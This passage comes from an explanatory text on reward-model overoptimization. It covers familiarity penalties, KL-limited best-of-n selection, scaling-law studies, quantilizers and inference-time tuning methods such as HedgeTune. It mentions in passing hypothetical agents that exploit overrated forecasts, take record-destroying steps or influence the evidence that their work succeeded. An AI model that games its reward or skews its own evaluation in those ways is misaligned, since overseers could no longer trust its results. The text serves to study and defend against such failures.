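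One method trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers sampled from the language model itself. This training needs prompts but no human ratings or correct solutions. The predictor's error should be small on answers like those it has seen and large on unusual ones, so the method lowers each answer's score in proportion to the squared error. A weight λ sets the balance, from 0 for the reward model alone to 1 for the penalty alone.

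Yu and colleagues tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters, which wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. They trained the predictor only on school math problems (GSM8K) but also tested it on harder math (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of problems where the selected answer was correct. "Best" is the highest accuracy reached at any number of answers.

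| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 answers | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 answers | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On the school problems, the combined score's best result was 3.3 points above the reward model's best, and with 512 answers it was 9.6 points ahead. The combined score's accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its best by 512 answers. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is a relative figure that compares the combined score's best result with the reward model's result at 512 answers.

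On the two harder sets, familiarity alone did better than the combination, so adding the reward model made the choices worse. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's top choice out of 512 was almost always wrong. Few overseers are that bad, and a penalty that helps such a weak reward model might help a good one much less.

Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a special mark. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the mark. The penalty moved it to 996th and raised a short, correct answer with the mark from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most answers are correct, but some don't follow the format, and the penalty filters those out. Filtering them out is an improvement if the format matters, but it doesn't show that the method recognizes bad reasoning.

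The predictor has to be accurate, but not so accurate that it also does well on unusual answers. For this reason, larger predictors led to slightly worse choices, even though they reproduced the reward model's activity more accurately. What the predictor learned to match mattered more than its size. When it learned to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy with 512 answers never rose above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of the original method.

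Yu and colleagues also analyze a simplified model in which each answer is a list of normally distributed features. The true value depends linearly on a few familiar features. The reward model weights these correctly but also gives weight to unfamiliar features that don't affect the true value. Its error is therefore normal and independent of the true value, as in the earlier model. There, the answer with the highest forecast has 71% of the best available value when σ = τ, regardless of the number of answers N.

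The penalty grows with the size of an answer's unfamiliar part. If it is strong enough, the penalized score is never much above the true value, so the argument about lower bounds applies. The penalty on the best answer then limits the regret. Since the true value doesn't depend on the unfamiliar features, the best answer is no more unfamiliar than a typical one, and this limit stays the same as N grows. The best available value keeps rising with N, so the share of it that the agent loses goes to zero.

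With a single unfamiliar feature and a penalty equal to the size of the error that feature causes, the penalty cancels every overestimate and doubles every underestimate. About half the answers then score exactly their true value, and the agent does at least as well as if it picked the best of that half. With 100 answers and σ = τ = 1, the selected answer is worth at least 2.2 on average, compared with 1.8 for the answer with the highest raw forecast and 2.5 for the best answer.

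This model explains how a penalty can help, but not why accuracy dropped in the experiments. In the model, choosing the answer with the highest raw forecast gives better answers as N grows. The model also assumes that an unfamiliar feature never makes an answer better. That may be nearly true in school math, where a correct solution usually looks like other solutions. It is much less likely to be true when an agent is looking for a new way to do a job, and the penalty could then rule out the best plans along with the overrated ones.

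## Selecting less strongly on the forecast

To shrink or penalize a forecast, the overseer needs some idea of how large its error might be. A simpler remedy is to keep the forecasts unchanged and have the agent select less strongly on them. An agent that picks the plan with the highest forecast out of four samples is less likely to choose one the overseer has badly overestimated than an agent that picks from 256.

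### Measuring the strength of selection

Researchers usually measure selection strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy from the reference policy, the same quantity as in the training penalty:

KL = Σ_a π(a) log[π(a)/π_ref(a)]

KL is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as the agent concentrates on actions that the reference policy rarely takes. If an agent always takes an action that the reference policy takes one time in ten, its KL is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

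For best-of-n, KL depends only on n. Rank every action the reference policy might propose by its forecast, and let u be an action's position in this ranking, from 0 to 1. The best of n proposals is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single proposal. KL is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected actions. For these, log u averages −1/n, so if no forecasts are tied,

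KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The next table shows how this relates to the selected action's average true value in two of the earlier examples. In the first, true values and errors are both normal with τ = σ = 1. In the second, each proposal is equally likely to be a familiar action worth 1 (σ = 0.2) or an unfamiliar one worth 0 (σ = 1).

| n | KL in nats | True value, equally noisy forecasts | True value, familiar and unfamiliar actions |
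|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.00 | under 0.01 |

In the first example, a limit on selection can only do harm. In the second, choosing from more proposals helps up to three or four, then makes the choice worse. Shrinkage would do better than any limit here, but the overseer would need to know which forecasts are unreliable. To set a limit, the overseer only needs to know roughly how many proposals give the best choice.

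### Where the peak lies for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this peak in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment, so they could compute the "true" score of any answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimized answers against the smaller models and recorded how the true score changed.

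Let d be the square root of KL. This is a natural scale because shifting a normal distribution by x standard deviations gives a KL of x²/2, so d is proportional to the shift. Under best-of-n, the average gain in true score closely followed

d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted numbers (this β is not the penalty strength from earlier). The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but under this formula it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and the gain there is 0.8. The whole gain would be gone at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers.

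Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The trend holds for averages, but results on individual questions are much less orderly. When the question was what is full of holes but still holds water, one small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. The highest-scoring of 100 answers was about a tornado, and its true score was much lower. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its true score was slightly higher than the sponge answer's.

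The true score peaked higher with larger reward models, and α and β changed smoothly with reward model size. More training data also raised true scores, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL at which the true score peaked.

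For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(α − β log d), and both the improvement and the later decline took much more KL than with best-of-n. A KL that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. A KL penalty during training had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the true score at a given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

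"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normal, independent errors would reduce the gain without reversing it. If that's right, replacing the reward model during training should help, since each new one learns from answers closer to those the policy now gives. Assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up, k rounds would increase the final true score by βd log k. This prediction comes from the fitted curve, and the experiments didn't test it.

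### Later revisions

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. But the same KL can go with different degrees of overoptimization in different models, even when the training method is the same. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests a method that rewards randomness in the policy. Its models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters didn't immediately collapse at KL values that went with severe overoptimization in its 2.8-billion-parameter model. KL can also be hard to record reliably. The saved values in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) include negative numbers, which are impossible for a true KL divergence, and the paper doesn't fit a scaling law to them.

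The largest revision concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given number of comparisons, M, can support. In their model, true values are independent and normal with standard deviation τ, and a fraction p of all answers suit any given prompt. A policy with a KL of at most K can then improve on the reference policy by at most

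τ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and give the policy no information about other answers. The expected best of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, so K should grow in proportion to log M. If K grows by the same amount as log M, doubling the data raises K by about 0.7 nats, which is roughly the effect of doubling n.

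To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true values and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found the peak gain for each amount of data by trying up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, √M explained 80.3%, and M explained 57.1%.

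Plain log M explained 99.0%, though, so this result is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The theorem also doesn't quite describe the experiment, since all the test answers were new and the reward models had to generalize to them. The theorem predicts that the gain levels off rather than falls, so an overseer can't use it to estimate how much harm excessive selection would do.

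### Quantilizers

These curves show average results for particular reward models, whereas a quantilizer gives a guarantee that holds however wrong the forecasts are. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-rated action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, illustrates the danger with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

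A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a careful employee might take. It ranks these actions by forecast and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. For example, an agent could sample 100 plans from the trusted distribution and pick at random one of the ten with the highest forecasts, which gives q = 0.1.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, π₀. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore

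Σ_a π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_a π₀(a)c(a)

A quantilizer limits the risk of harm even if the overseer doesn't know about the harm or leaves it out of the forecast. Suppose one in 10,000 of the steps a careful employee would propose destroys customer records. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes such a step at most one time in 1,000, even if the overseer gives the destructive steps the highest forecasts. An agent that always takes the highest-rated action would take such a step whenever it could find one.

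The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If that distribution's own expected cost is c₀, an overseer who can tolerate an expected cost of at most c must choose q no smaller than c₀/c. A policy that imitates careful employees may also do terrible things more or less often than they do, because such events are rare in the data. The guarantee applies to a single choice, so if an agent quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 1/2, a harmful sequence of steps can become up to 1,024 times as likely. Quantilizing complete plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over such plans.

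### Why a KL limit is weaker

Best-of-n gives the same kind of guarantee. Its density, n uⁿ⁻¹, is never more than n, so its expected cost is at most n times that of the reference policy. A limit on KL gives much weaker protection, because KL averages the logarithm of the change in probability, and a huge increase for one rare action can add little to that average. Best-of-16 makes a one-in-10,000 disaster at most 16 times as likely. Another policy with the same KL of 1.84 nats could cause that disaster 26% of the time.

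With heavy-tailed errors, a KL limit may not restrain the forecast at all. In the earlier example with Student t errors and σ = 1, about one forecast in 5 billion exceeds 1,000. Suppose a policy takes actions with forecasts that high 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference policy. Its average forecast rises by more than 10, but the average true value barely changes, because nearly all of these forecasts are errors. The KL is only 0.17 nats, less than for best-of-2. With normal errors, no policy with the same KL could raise the average forecast by as much as 1.

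Changing the strength of the KL penalty doesn't solve this, because the policy can raise its average forecast without limit while its KL goes to zero. In practice, the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly had light tails, and training might never find a one-in-5-billion action. But if it does, the penalty won't do much to discourage that action.

### Choosing the limit when the model is in use

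Developers can also limit selection at inference time, when a trained model produces answers and its policy no longer changes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what best-of-n can guarantee if scores are between 0 and 1 and the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is ε. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, its regret compared with some better policy is at most

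C/n + ε√n

C measures how rarely the reference policy gives the better policy's answers. If the better policy is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, and 10% of the reference policy's answers are correct, C is 10. As n increases, the first term shrinks because the agent is more likely to sample a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so the average squared error among selected answers can be as high as nε².

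The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the guaranteed regret is then proportional to ε^(2/3). In the worst case, no method can do better than regret proportional to ε, but Huang and colleagues designed one that achieves this. InferenceTimePessimism gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (V − v₀)/β)

where β sets the strength of selection and v₀ is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. It then goes through sampled answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Despite its name, the method doesn't lower the forecasts as a conservative estimate would. It limits selection through the χ² divergence, half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy, which penalizes large increases in probability much more than KL does. For the policy that chose forecasts above 1,000 in 1% of cases, KL was 0.17, but the χ² divergence is about 240,000.

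The next table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with a budget of 8,192 answers per problem. The figures are percentage improvements in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers, with best-of-n first and InferenceTimePessimism second.

| Reward model | School math (GSM8K) | Math and chemistry questions (MMLU) | Harder math (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
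| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

Limiting selection prevented most of the damage from the weakest reward model, but made little difference with Llama-RM. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the new method, because the researchers report its best β but don't tune n for best-of-n. They suspect the gap between the two methods is small because answers to these tasks are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal in that case.

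*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a sample of answers with both forecasts and true scores to find the selection strength at which the true score peaks. It can tune n for best-of-n, and it can also tune soft best-of-n, which samples n answers and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λV). At λ = 0 the choice ignores the forecasts, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

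The method relies on a theorem that the average true score has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded, non-negative true score, but it fails for some of them. If an answer at position u in the ranking has a true score of u − 0.9u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰, the best-of-n average rises to 0.56 at n = 4, falls to 0.40 at n = 50 and then rises toward 0.6. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if the true score changes direction at most once as the forecast rises. Otherwise, it's safer to check the whole range of n than to stop at the first peak.

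In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the true score equal to the forecast, except among the top-scoring answers, where the true score fell as the forecast rose. When the top 5% of answers were affected, tuned soft best-of-n scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50. They also trained small reward models on a larger one's labels, as Coste and colleagues had. Tuning found the peak when the true score rose and then fell, and the best setting was λ = 0 when the forecasts were misleading from the start.

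HedgeTune needs true scores, which the overseer of a long task doesn't have when giving approval. But it needs them only once, so a company could use the results of past migrations to set n for later ones. Using outcomes to choose one number gives an agent much less opportunity to hack than using them as the reward. The chosen n could still be too high if the agent influenced the evidence that those migrations worked, or if later plans differ from the earlier ones.

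### What a limit gives up

Limiting how strongly the agent selects on the forecasts loses the most value when the forecasts are good, because there are fewer errors to avoid. In the example with normal errors and σ = τ = 1, reducing n from 256 to 4 lowers the selected action's average true value from 2.00 to 0.73. With perfect forecasts, the same reduction lowers it from 2.83 to 1.03.

A quantilizer is most likely to miss plans that are excellent but unusual. If the trusted distribution produces the best plan once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most once in 100 times, even if the overseer correctly gives it the highest forecast every time. Making q smaller would help the agent choose such plans more often, but would weaken the guarantee against rare disasters by the same factor. An overseer can reduce this problem by setting different limits for different kinds of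 decision. The migration agent could choose among hundreds of ways to write a comparison script, which staff can check before it runs, but only among a few ways to delete the old database.
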